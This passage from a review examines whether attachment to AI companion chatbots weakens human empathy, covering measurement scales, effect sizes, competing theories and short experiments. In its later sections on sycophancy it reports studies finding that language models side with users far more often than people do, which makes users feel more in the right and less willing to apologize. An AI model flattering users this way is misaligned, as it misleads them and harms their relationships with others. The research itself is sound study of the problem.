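The UCLA Loneliness Scale is the usual measure of loneliness. Fang and colleagues used the eight-item version, in which respondents rate how often they have feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Participants averaged 2.22 at the start of the trial. Because the scale measures a feeling, scores can change without any change in a person's social life. Someone whose score drops after a month with a chatbot may be seeing more of their friends, or may be seeing less of them and no longer mind.

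For that reason, Fang and colleagues also used the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale. Respondents report how many relatives and friends they are in touch with at least once a month, could talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Each answer is scored from 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people). The scale is good at identifying people who have almost no one, but poor at detecting social displacement, in which time with a technology replaces time with people. If Ben swaps a weekly dinner with Ana for a monthly phone call, his score might not change.

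Time-use reports measure this more directly. Respondents estimate how long they spend with friends, with family or with a chatbot, either in hours or by choosing a band. Chen and colleagues offered six bands for daily AI use, from under 15 minutes to over three hours. People remember how they spent their time badly, and a top band that starts at three hours groups heavy users with people who talk to an AI all day. Software can log time with a chatbot more accurately, but it doesn't record time spent with friends in person. Even time in the app takes some guesswork when people type, because a user who pauses between messages could be thinking or could have stepped away.

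Experience sampling reduces memory errors. Several times a day, people get a prompt on their phone and answer a few questions about what they are doing or feeling now, or have done in the past few minutes. The studies of everyday empathy described earlier used this method. Its weakness is that people tend to ignore the prompts at important moments, such as when a friend is crying.

Fang and colleagues collected daily mood ratings immediately before and after each chatbot session. Those ratings can show whether a chat cheered someone up, but they don't cover the rest of the day.

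### Questionnaires about empathy

The best-known empathy questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis developed in the early 1980s. Respondents rate from 0 to 4 how well each of 28 statements describes them. The statements form four subscales of seven, so each subscale has a maximum score of 28. The subscales are perspective taking, empathic concern, personal distress (feeling anxious or helpless when someone else is in trouble) and fantasy (the tendency to get caught up in the feelings of characters in books and films).

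Adding the four subscales into one "empathy" score is a mistake. Someone who panics more in emergencies would get a higher total, even though panicking doesn't help the person in trouble. The fantasy subscale is a particular problem in research on AI companions, because people who enjoy getting absorbed in fiction may also enjoy role-play with a chatbot. None of the subscales is a clean measure of affective empathy. Personal distress comes closest, but it covers a person's own alarm at a crisis and leaves out shared joy.

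People are also poor judges of their own skill. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019) combined the results of many studies and found that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy explained only about 1% of the variation in their scores on tests of it. The questionnaire may still be a fair guide to what people value and try to do, but a change in the score could reflect a change in self-image. After a month with a chatbot that never loses patience, Ben might start to think of himself as impatient and rate himself lower, even though he treats Ana as he did before.

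### Tests of reading other people

In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at 36 photographs showing only the area around someone's eyes. For each, they choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling, and their score is the number they get right. Someone guessing at random would get about nine right. The 286 Italian ChatGPT users in the study by Suriano and colleagues averaged about 21.

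The answer key is the test's main weakness. Nobody recorded what the people in the photographs were feeling, so the "correct" word is the one that the test's creators chose and most judges agreed with. Some of the words are fairly unusual, which gives people with a large vocabulary an advantage. The test also covers only one part of theory of mind. It doesn't measure whether people can work out what someone else believes, such as Ana's belief that Ben was still at home.

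Higgins and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 1,400 studies that had used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Most reported no evidence that its scores were valid, and the evidence that others reported often fell short of normal standards. The reviewers concluded that results based on the test are largely uninterpretable. Suriano and colleagues acknowledge the dispute but note that the test remains among the most widely recommended. Its popularity is a weak defence, because although it makes results easier to compare with those of older studies, those studies share any flaw in the test.

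Empathic accuracy tasks come closer to measuring what people mean by understanding someone, because the right answers come from the person being judged. Suppose a researcher films Ana while she describes a bad week at work. Ana then watches the recording and rates, moment by moment, how good or bad she felt. Ben watches it too and rates how he thinks she felt, and his score is the correlation between the two sets of ratings. But his score also depends on how openly Ana shows her feelings, and he can do fairly well just by assuming that people feel bad when they talk about bad things. To compare two people fairly, researchers need to show them the same recordings.

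All of these tests measure capacity. To measure willingness, researchers need a situation in which someone could easily do nothing. The card task described earlier creates one. Researchers can also tell participants about someone who has had a setback, invite them to send that person a message, and record how long they spend on it. Participants have to give up that time, so it's harder to exaggerate than a rating. But slow typists will look kinder than they are, and a long message may comfort someone less than a short one from a person who has understood the problem. Researchers can therefore have raters score the messages as well, preferably without knowing who has been using a chatbot.

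### Whose empathy?

A study can report a result about "empathy" and AI companions without measuring how anyone feels about another person, because the word may refer to any of the following.

| What the study measures | Ben's case | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| How empathic the chatbot seems | He thinks it really understands him | He rates the chatbot |
| How much empathy the user feels for the chatbot | He feels sorry for it when it apologizes | He rates his sympathy, or researchers score his messages to it |
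| How much empathy the user feels for people | He notices that Ana is worn out, and cares | Questionnaires, accuracy tasks or comforting behaviour toward people |

Ratings of how empathic a chatbot seems, such as those from the Singapore students, are hard to interpret, partly because people mean different things by "empathic". Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had felt that a chatbot was empathic. Between them, the interviewees described empathy as understanding, sharing a feeling, caring, expressing it and helping. Most thought that AI could understand and help but could not share their feelings or care about them. The same chatbot might therefore get a high empathy rating from someone who takes the word to mean understanding and a low one from someone who takes it to mean caring.

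In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied users' empathy for a chatbot. The 244 participants, who knew the chatbot was an AI, worked with it to label 20 pictures, for instance by sorting cats from owls. The chatbot labelled the first 12 pictures correctly and the last eight incorrectly. It then apologized and blamed its working conditions, complaining of poor cooling, dust and long hours.

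The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version of the chatbot. Half of the participants worked with "Jamie", whose profile picture was the outline of a person, and half with "AI-Bot-002", which had a picture of a robot. The versions also differed in whether the chatbot expressed emotions such as sadness and self-blame, and whether it used emojis. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt sympathy, compassion and similar feelings, and from 1 to 5 how much they had tried to imagine the chatbot's situation.

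Participants felt more empathy for the chatbot when it was named Jamie than when it was named AI-Bot-002. Affective empathy averaged 4.34 for Jamie and 3.71 for AI-Bot-002, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. The gap in cognitive empathy was smaller (3.39 and 3.15). Whether the chatbot expressed emotions mattered much more than its name. Affective empathy averaged 4.77 when it did and 3.26 when it stated only facts, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. Emojis had no clear effect on either kind of empathy.

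Li and colleagues also scored all 976 messages that participants wrote in this conversation, from 1 for a reply that denied the chatbot's feelings to 9 for one that recognized them and offered real support. Jamie received more comfort than AI-Bot-002, with average scores of about 2.9 and 2.4 when converted back from the logarithms in the paper. Scores of 3 and below are for messages that offer no emotional support, but the scores varied widely enough to suggest that a large minority of participants offered the chatbot at least some comfort.

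The cognitive empathy scores came from participants' ratings of how hard they had tried to imagine the chatbot's situation. The hot, dusty workplace didn't exist, so the experiment couldn't test how accurately they imagined it. An empathic accuracy task needs someone who can say how they really felt, which a chatbot can't do. The experiment also didn't measure empathy for people, so its ratings of sympathy for a chatbot can't show whether someone who felt sorry for Jamie was generally soft-hearted, was practising empathy that would carry over to people, or had a little less patience with people afterwards.

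### How large is a small effect?

In a hypothetical study, researchers randomly assign 400 people to use an AI companion for two months and 400 to go without. Everyone then completes the perspective-taking subscale. The companion users average 17 out of 28 and the others average 18, with a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. Dividing the one-point difference by the standard deviation gives a d of 0.20, which psychologists usually call small.

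If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen companion user would score below a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. (The formula is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Here that is Φ(0.14), or 0.556.) About 42% of the companion users would still score above the other group's average, so a single score wouldn't show whether someone had been using a companion.

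A small shift in the average can cause a proportionally larger change in the share of people with extreme scores. In this example, the share scoring below 10 would rise from about 5.5% to 8.1%, an increase of nearly half. For every million users, that would be about 26,000 more people.

Small studies also often miss small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.20, a study needs about 390 people in each group. With 50 in each, it would miss the effect more than four times out of five. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

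Surveys usually report correlations instead. If a survey found a correlation of −0.20 between hours spent with a companion and perspective taking, hours of use would account for 4% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in perspective taking, because −0.20 squared is 0.04. If guessing the average score for everyone were typically off by 5 points, also knowing each person's hours would reduce the error to 4.9 points. "Account for" doesn't imply causation here, since the same correlation could appear if people who find others hard to understand were more likely to start using a chatbot.

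Unreliable scales make correlations look weaker than they are. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If the true correlation is −0.30 and both scales have a reliability of 0.70, the observed correlation will be about −0.21. Researchers can correct for this, but the correction doesn't make a scale more valid. If a test of theory of mind mostly measures vocabulary, a more reliable version will still mostly measure vocabulary, only more consistently.

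## Theories of why attachment might weaken, preserve or strengthen empathy

Theories differ on how a bond with a chatbot could change the way someone treats other people. Some predict that users will become less able to understand others, some that they will stop making the effort, and some that they will stay much the same or even become a little kinder. Because these are different kinds of change, one study is unlikely to settle which theories are right.

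### Loss of practice

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, argues in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* that people get better at understanding others by dealing with their differences. Friends disagree with us and need things at inconvenient times, and this "friction" teaches us to put ourselves in their place. A chatbot makes no such demands. It "has no stake in the conversation" and no life in which the user plays a part.

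The argument that attachment weakens empathy rests on four premises: empathy is a skill that fades without use, people maintain it mainly by dealing with others who have needs, a chatbot has no needs, and time with a chatbot replaces time with people. If all four are true, people who use a companion heavily for months should get worse at an empathic accuracy task, and those who now see less of their friends should get worse the fastest. Someone who chats for an hour a night instead of watching television should not get worse.

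The last premise is the easiest to doubt. Participants in Depow and colleagues' study reported nine opportunities to empathize a day. If Ben has anywhere near that many, he would have to withdraw from people a great deal before he ran short of practice. Turkle's own evidence also raises a question about the first premise. In a 2015 interview with MIT News, she said that empathy levels recover after only five days at a summer camp without phones, because the campers talk to each other. An ability that comes back in five days can't have decayed very far, so perhaps the campers had just been paying less attention to each other.

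A chatbot can also appear to have needs. Turkle's early research covered Tamagotchis, digital pets that prompted their owners to feed them and clean up after them. Owners grew fond of the pets by caring for them. Replika users who comfort their chatbot do something similar. But a Tamagotchi's needs are few and obvious, so looking after one requires diligence more than insight.

According to Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), Turkle thinks AI companions condition people to be less willing to feel vulnerable or to respect vulnerability in others. Tests of empathic accuracy would not detect this loss of willingness.

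### An earlier alarm, about phones

Turkle (2015) made much the same argument about phones and texting in *Reclaiming Conversation*. She cited a 40% decline in "the markers for empathy among college students" over 20 years, most of it in the final ten, and wrote that researchers linked the decline to digital communication. Enough time has passed to check whether her concern was justified.

The 40 percent figure goes back to Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing's *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2011). They combined 72 samples, with 13,737 students in total, who had completed parts of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index between 1979 and 2009. Empathic concern fell most, followed by perspective taking. The other two subscales, fantasy and personal distress, did not change significantly. In *Empathy*, a University of Michigan press release, Konrath described students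 as "about 40 percent lower in empathy" than those of 20 or 30 years before.

Saying that students had lost 40% of their empathy makes the fall sound larger than it was. Language Log's *Psycho kids today* worked out from the published graph that the average score for empathic concern had dropped from about 3.9 to 3.5, or roughly 10%. Scientific American reported that almost 75% of recent students rated themselves below the earlier average. The two figures are compatible. If scores follow a bell curve, 75% of people will be below the old average when the new one is about two thirds of a standard deviation lower, which is a substantial shift.

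In *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2024) found that both perspective taking and empathic concern had risen again since 2009. Perspective taking also rose in the American Freshman Survey, and empathic concern in Monitoring the Future, another national survey of young people. According to a press release distributed by Public (2024), empathy had almost returned to its 1970s highs.

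Smartphones and social media spread rapidly in those same years, so the decline should have continued if they were its main cause. In China, however, students' empathy fell between 2009 and 2019, according to *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, which links the fall to wider moral change in Chinese society. It is hard to blame a technology for a fall in one country when scores rose in another that had also adopted it.

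The recovery may not be complete. *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?* (Vitaglione and Van Allen, 2024) found that one cognitive measure was still falling while the decline in an affective one had reversed, but it had only 178 participants. National averages can also hide an effect, since phones may have reduced empathy while something else raised it by more. Konrath and colleagues found some evidence that the trends are related to recent changes in how people deal with each other. All of these scores are based on students' self-reports.

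The comparison with chatbots is imperfect too, because a message to a chatbot, unlike a text message, doesn't reach a person who may be hurt by it and reply. The American data also end in 2018, before ChatGPT existed. The episode is a good reason to distrust anyone who infers a loss of empathy from the spread of a technology, but it can't show that chatbots are harmless.

### Offloading

People could also become less empathetic without using a chatbot themselves. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025) argue in *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* that AI will discourage people from both seeking empathy and giving it. Asking a friend for comfort is often an imposition, therapy can be expensive, and friends tend to offer advice when someone only wants sympathy. A chatbot gives sympathy at any hour, so Ana tells ChatGPT about her bad week instead of telling her friend Ben. Ben doesn't mind,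 because comforting people is tiring and sometimes uncomfortable. He gives her less empathy because an AI can give it, or already has, which is known as empathy offloading.

This argument holds only if people find empathy demanding enough to avoid when they have an excuse, and accept a chatbot as an excuse. If it is right, the friends and partners of chatbot users will offer less comfort once they know about the chatbot, whether or not they use one themselves. In the *Go Cry to GPT* experiments, people became less willing to empathize with someone who had received support from AI. Shastry is now running a three-week diary study of couples in which one or both partners discuss their problems with ChatGPT.

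But doing less for someone who needs less isn't necessarily unkind. If Ana's sister had spent the evening with her, Ben might just send a short message, and nobody would think worse of him. He might use the time he saved to call another friend who had no one to talk to. Offloading reduces kindness overall only if the effort people save on chatbot users doesn't go to anyone else.

Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that comforting a friend builds the relationship, so that each can turn to the other in future. On this view, if Ana turns to ChatGPT instead of Ben, they miss a chance to strengthen their friendship, even if ChatGPT comforts her perfectly well. One evening wouldn't matter much, but a year of them could leave two people who no longer think of calling each other.

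Ben might also offload expressing empathy by having a chatbot write his messages to Ana. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, compare this to relying on GPS, which might make people worse at finding their way around their own city. They add that the tool could also help people express empathy better by correcting for their biases. In a study Ong cites, readers often rated messages from volunteers on a mental health platform as more empathic when AI had suggested improvements. But a better message doesn't show that the volunteer understood the person better, since someone could accept every suggestion without reading it closely.

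*Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026) extends the idea to workplaces. It proposes an "Empathy Displacement Theory", in which simulated empathy can replace and distort human empathy in individuals, relationships and organisations. The theory is so far a set of propositions for other researchers to test.

### Raised expectations

In an interview with Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, Turkle said that "we start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver." Inzlicht and colleagues similarly worry that people who get used to empathy that never runs out might react badly to a friend's more limited sympathy and end up lonelier. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, add that people might lose patience with human emotions, which require effort and compromise.

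One theory is that people judge support against what they are used to, so those who get used to a chatbot's support find their friends' support disappointing by comparison and become less patient with them. Suppose Ben complains about work and his friend Ana replies, "that sounds rough, call you tomorrow". He would once have thought this was kind, but after a month with a chatbot that answers at once and at length, he might find it cold.

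At that point Ben's own empathy hasn't changed either. He has become harder to please. His empathy for Ana would decline only if he then avoided her or stopped making an effort. A good test would therefore track both companion users' satisfaction with friends and their empathy. If the theory is right, users should come to rate the same message from a friend as less supportive, and their satisfaction should fall before their empathy does. Trials that assign people to weeks of chatbot use have begun to examine the first part of this sequence.

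One reason to doubt the theory is that people seem to hold chatbots and friends to different standards. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. Readers rated text by AI as more empathic than text by humans, but they gave lower ratings when they believed a text came from AI. One explanation is that people value human empathy partly because it takes effort. Ben may appreciate Ana's short reply because she wrote it on a busy day, even if ChatGPT gives him a longer one.

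Still, reading one message in a study is very different from relying on a chatbot every night. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth, thinks some users could come to prefer a sycophantic model that always affirms them, and become alienated from other people as a result. If so, people may get used to a chatbot's sympathy even if they know it takes no effort.

### A supplement to scarce human empathy

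Inzlicht and colleagues mention these risks in an article that mostly defends empathic AI. The four had previously disagreed about what empathy is and whether it is good, but they agree that people benefit from feeling understood and that chatbots can help them feel that way.

Their argument starts from the shortage of human empathy. People get tired of empathizing, avoid it with strangers and give more of it to members of their own group. When the authors tried ChatGPT on prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments, it expressed empathy consistently and did not seem to favour any group. They also cite a study in which health professionals compared answers to patients' questions on Reddit and thought ChatGPT had a better bedside manner than the doctors. In another study, people who confided in a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who confided in a person.

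If chatbots supplement human empathy, users should feel better supported while receiving as much empathy from friends as before. Those who previously received the least should benefit most. No firm prediction about users' own empathy follows from this argument. Someone who has calmed down after a bad day may have more patience for other people, but that claim needs separate evidence.

In an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, Turkle objects to treating the shortage as a given. She complains that society defunds therapy and social work, and then technology companies offer a chatbot as the solution. Landes and Everett think that using AI as a substitute devalues empathy by making it a product that people buy from companies. These are serious objections to replacing social workers with software, but they don't show that talking to a chatbot will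 leave a lonely person worse off or less kind.

Sycophancy is a more direct problem for the argument. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that unconditional empathy can validate harmful behaviour, such as someone's desire to exploit a person close to them. In a milder case, Ben might complain to a chatbot that Ana is selfish for cancelling dinner. If the chatbot agrees, he feels understood, but he may be less inclined to ask why she was so tired, and the empathy he receives could reduce the empathy he shows her.

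### Carrying habits over to people

*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) argues that conversations with a chatbot can be practice for dealing with people, for better or worse. In the loss-of-practice argument, they are time away from that practice. The paper suggests that when a chatbot seems to have a humanlike mind, users apply the same mental model to it that they use for people, so the habits they develop with the chatbot can carry over to how they treat people.

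Users can attribute mental states to a chatbot without believing that it is conscious. Guingrich and Graziano describe a study by Banks in which 469 people were each introduced to one of four agents named "Ray", three of them AIs and one human. Participants explained Ray's behaviour in classic theory of mind puzzles and said directly whether they thought Ray had a mind. They implicitly attributed mental states to the humanlike AIs, but this was unrelated to their direct answers.

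Guingrich and Graziano describe two ways that behavior toward an AI could affect behavior toward humans. In "relief", people do something with an AI and then do less of it with humans, as when someone shouts at a chatbot and is calmer with their family. In "practice", they do more of it with humans. Guingrich and Graziano think practice is more likely, in part because research on catharsis has found that venting anger doesn't reduce aggression and can increase it.

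Guingrich and Graziano's most vivid evidence comes from a study of 18 families with voice assistants that lasted an average of 58 weeks per family. Children who gave loud commands to the device sometimes used the same aggressive tone with friends and relatives. One parent said of a son who shouted when ignored, "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too." The parent's explanation is simpler than theirs. A child who finds that shouting works may try it elsewhere, whether or not he thinks the device has a mind. Voice assistants that take commands also differ quite a lot from a chatbot that asks about someone's day.

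The theory predicts that people who are regularly kind to a humanlike chatbot will become kinder to others, while people who insult it will become harsher. Both effects should be stronger when the chatbot seems to have a mind. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to comfort or berate a chatbot for several weeks, vary how humanlike it is, and then observe how they treat a stranger. The predicted harm is relevant to AI companions because chatbots often play along with users who harass them, as Chu and colleagues found.

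An experiment by Velez and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano discuss, complicates the theory that attachment to AI might strengthen empathy. The 184 participants played a video game with a partner they believed was either a person or a computer, then decided how many credits to share with a stranger. Among those with a helpful partner, participants who thought it was a computer gave the stranger less, and expected less in return, than those who thought it was human. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the computer player didn't seem human enough to activate the right mental model, but that modern AI might seem human enough to do so.

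That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since anyone can explain away a disappointing result by saying the chatbot was not humanlike enough. Researchers would need to measure how much of a mind participants saw in the chatbot before looking at how they treated the stranger. Even then, manners such as patience and a polite tone are more likely to carry over than skill at understanding people.

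### Filling a gap that already exists

The compensation view holds that people turn to chatbots because they lack human support. Some participants in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* would have preferred a close friend or a mental health professional but felt they could reach neither. If that is typical, having few friends may lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it, and chatbots would fill time that users would otherwise have spent alone.

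On this view, people should be lonely before they start using a companion chatbot and should use it less when they find company, as did the Replika user who lost interest after the pandemic. Taking the chatbot away shouldn't make them see their friends more. Their empathy should stay about the same, because the chatbot has replaced few occasions for it.

Researchers had earlier asked similar questions about television, with mixed results. Rubin, Perse and Powell (1985) found that lonely people relied more on television but did not have stronger parasocial bonds with local newscasters, which fits poorly with the idea that such bonds are mainly a substitute for friends. Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009) found more support for that idea. People reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely, and thinking about one reduced the drop in mood and self-esteem that a threat to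 a close relationship usually causes. Neither study tracked whether viewers later spent less time with friends.

Relief can also have a drawback. The Association for Psychological Science points out that loneliness, though unpleasant, motivates people to seek company. If Ben has argued with Ana and a chatbot makes him feel better, he may be slower to apologize. A companion could therefore make up for a lack of human contact that it didn't cause, while also helping to prolong it. This risk is small for someone who is housebound or has no one to call, but larger for someone who could make up with a friend by sending a message.

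The supplement and compensation views are easy to confuse because both are fairly optimistic. Inzlicht and colleagues, who take the supplement view, think people with friends can benefit too, since even good friends get tired. The compensation view concerns who uses companions and what they would otherwise be doing, and it could be true even if the chatbot did not benefit them.

### AI as scaffolding for reflection

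Landes and Everett propose using AI to help people develop empathy for each other, which they call moral scaffolding. They consider the chatbot's own "empathy" fake, but think any empathy the user develops by reflecting on other people would be real.

Landes and Everett expect chatbots to increase empathy only under particular conditions. Research shows that training can improve empathy, but they think moral growth takes directed effort, and people seem to put less effort into tasks when they use language models. They therefore consider it "extraordinarily unlikely" that undirected use would make anyone more empathetic.

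Instead, they would add AI to training methods that already work. In some nursing courses, for example, trainees play a patient or practise talking to one. A chatbot could take the other role in a text version, with hidden instructions to raise certain topics. It could also ask follow-up questions about what trainees write about a case, so that they think harder about it. The prediction is that people who do such exercises will improve more than people who chat freely with the same model for the same amount of time.

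The exercises might work less well than this. People may take them less seriously when they know the patient is a machine, and text leaves out facial expressions, hesitation and tone of voice. Landes and Everett also warn that people could learn a culturally narrow idea of empathy from the models, and that companies might encourage users to empathize with their products. They add that relying on AI too often, even in training, could make people less practised at empathizing spontaneously.

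None of this requires a bond with the chatbot. Attachment might help if it kept people coming back to the exercises, or hinder the training if they resented a companion that questioned their side of an argument. Landes and Everett also fear that trainees would learn to say the right things without forming a real connection. If a study scored only their written replies, this could look like success.

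## Short experiments on empathy and perspective-taking

Most of these theories concern months or years of use, but researchers can test parts of them in short experiments. They usually assign people to groups at random, tell them something about AI or have them chat with it for a few minutes, and then measure how they judge or treat someone else. No other studies measure empathy toward people as directly. But ten minutes is too short to form a bond with a new chatbot, so the experiments show how AI affects people who aren't attached to it. Applying the results to people who are attached takes some guesswork.

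### Comforting someone who has already talked to AI

If people offload empathy to AI, they should give less of it to someone an AI has already comforted. Madhulika Shastry and Kurt Gray tested this in four preregistered studies, reported in *Go Cry to GPT*. In the first, people who thought AI was more capable of empathy were more willing to leave comforting others to it. That might only mean that people who dislike comforting others prefer to believe a machine can do it, so in the second study the researchers varied how they portrayed AI. Portraying it as more capable of empathy increased offloading.

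In the last two studies, learning that someone had received emotional support from a chatbot made participants less willing to empathize with that person. They did less perspective-taking in the third study and gave fewer empathic responses in the fourth. A conference abstract for *Go Cry to GPT* also lists less empathic questioning, weaker intentions to help and less time spent comforting others, which is the most convincing of these measures.

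These participants were observers of someone else's AI use, like Ben when he hears that Ana has already told ChatGPT about her bad week. Their behaviour suggests that Ana may receive less care from other people, but it doesn't show whether she now cares less about them. If her friends ask fewer questions because they know about the chatbot, she has one more reason to go back to it, but establishing that would take a much longer study.

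The participants became less willing to empathize, not less able to, and perhaps only because the person who had received support from AI needed less comfort. To show that AI makes a difference, researchers would need to compare that person with someone who had received the same support from a friend. The abstracts also give the direction of the effects but not their size, so it's unclear whether a friend would write one sentence less or stop calling. Shastry's diary study of couples should be a better guide to close relationships, since partners have many reasons to comfort each other that participants in an experiment don't.

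### Taking the user's side

A user who tells a chatbot about an argument gives it only one side of the story. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models sided with the user. They used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted against the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time. On more general requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's actions or plans 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher.

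The paper's best-known figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, seems to be the average of those two gaps, which would make it a difference in percentage points. The Reddit gap is large partly because the researchers picked only cases where voters had condemned the poster, which set the human approval rate at zero. The models tested included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and newer models may behave differently.

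Sycophantic replies are often subtle. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the first two, people imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts, without knowing that voters had sided against the poster. They read a reply that approved or disapproved of what the poster had done, and then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They also rated from 1 to 7 how right they felt and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and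 discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Conflict | Participants | Change in feeling right | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences in points between people who got a sycophantic reply and people who got a disapproving one. They were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds or cared about the person involved. Half a point is still about a 10% drop in willingness to make amends after a single conversation. When people wrote messages to the other person, about 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. These messages are closer to real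 behaviour than ratings are, but the analysis was exploratory.

A warm, humanlike tone did not strengthen the effect of a sycophantic reply on either rating. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. The harm seems to come from the agreement itself, so a general-purpose assistant with no persona could cause it as easily as a Replika. However, a few friendly sentences are very different from a year-long bond, and someone who is attached to a chatbot might give its opinion more weight than these participants did.

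Participants also rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to a chatbot that had taken their side. According to Stanford, they thought the sycophantic and critical chatbots were equally objective. People who want a neutral opinion may therefore not notice when a chatbot is siding with them.

In a letter to *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned whether highly rated online comments and expert replies were the right human baseline for judging AI flattery, according to Simanaitis Says (2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that strangers with no stake in the conflict are a sensible comparison, because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They agreed that people close to the user might respond differently, and said it was an open question whether the gap would be larger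 or smaller.

For people who use a chatbot in place of a friend, the relevant comparison is with friends. ChatGPT's agreement changes little if Ben would otherwise have complained about Ana to a brother who always backs him. But if he would have talked to a friend who knows them both, he may have missed hearing that Ana had been working late all week. Meng's objection does not undermine the three experiments, however, because they compared one kind of AI reply with another.

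### Feeling right while still seeing the other side

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how people feel about their own relationships, but it also includes a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people on conflicts. After one conversation, participants who had talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person in the conflict more, or take that person's perspective less, than those who had talked to a neutral one.

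Both findings can be true, although this one appears to contradict Cheng's results. Cheng and Lee also co-wrote the second paper.

The first reason is that the studies used different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic AI with one that told people they had behaved badly, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with one that tried not to take sides. Suppose Ben would rate how right he was at 5.2 after a flattering chat, 4.6 after a neutral one and 4.2 after a critical one. Comparing the flattering and critical chats would show a difference of 1 point, but flattery would account for only 0.6 of it and criticism for the other 0.4. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to solve this by using a second AI pass to remove any validating language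 from the neutral replies. If some approval still got through, their experiment would understate the effect of sycophancy.

The two papers also measured different outcomes. One measured people's judgments about themselves, such as whether they were right and should apologize, while the other measured blame and perspective-taking, which concern the other person. Ben can understand that Ana was exhausted and still think that she should be the one to apologize. Cheng and colleagues did find that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, but that finding describes the chatbot's text. Someone who has known Ana for years can probably work out her point of view without a chatbot's help.

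Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on perspective-taking, and their study was large enough to make that result informative. If they split their participants evenly between the two chatbots, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. A large effect from one conversation is therefore unlikely, but they could have missed a small effect or one that builds up over many conversations.

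Together, the experiments suggest that people can be less willing to repair a relationship after talking to a chatbot that takes their side than after talking to one that challenges them. Neither paper shows that people become less able to understand the person they argued with, though that person may still want an apology even if they are understood.

### When machines seem more human

An AI could also change how people see humans in general. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, propose that people who see a humanlike mind in a machine start to put machines and humans in the same category. Since they still think the machine has less of a mind than a person, this lowers their view of people. Kim and McGill call this assimilation.

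In their first experiment, 195 people watched a short video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Both groups read the same description of it as a search and rescue robot. Dancing made the robot seem to have more of a mind (3.29 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.51). Participants then rated their support for three ways a company could treat its workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their every movement with a wristband. Average support was 3.04 after the dancing video and 2.64 after the parkour video (d = 0.38). The difference was clear for the shakes and the capsules, but could have been due to chance for the wristband.

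Kim and McGill found the same pattern with a smart mirror for home workouts. They told 202 people about either its encouraging personal messages or its accurate measurements, and hearing about the messages led to more support for harsh workplace practices (d = 0.40). Their *Methodological Details Appendix* also reports that people gave less to charity after encountering AI agents that looked more human, but the appearance of agents without AI made no difference.

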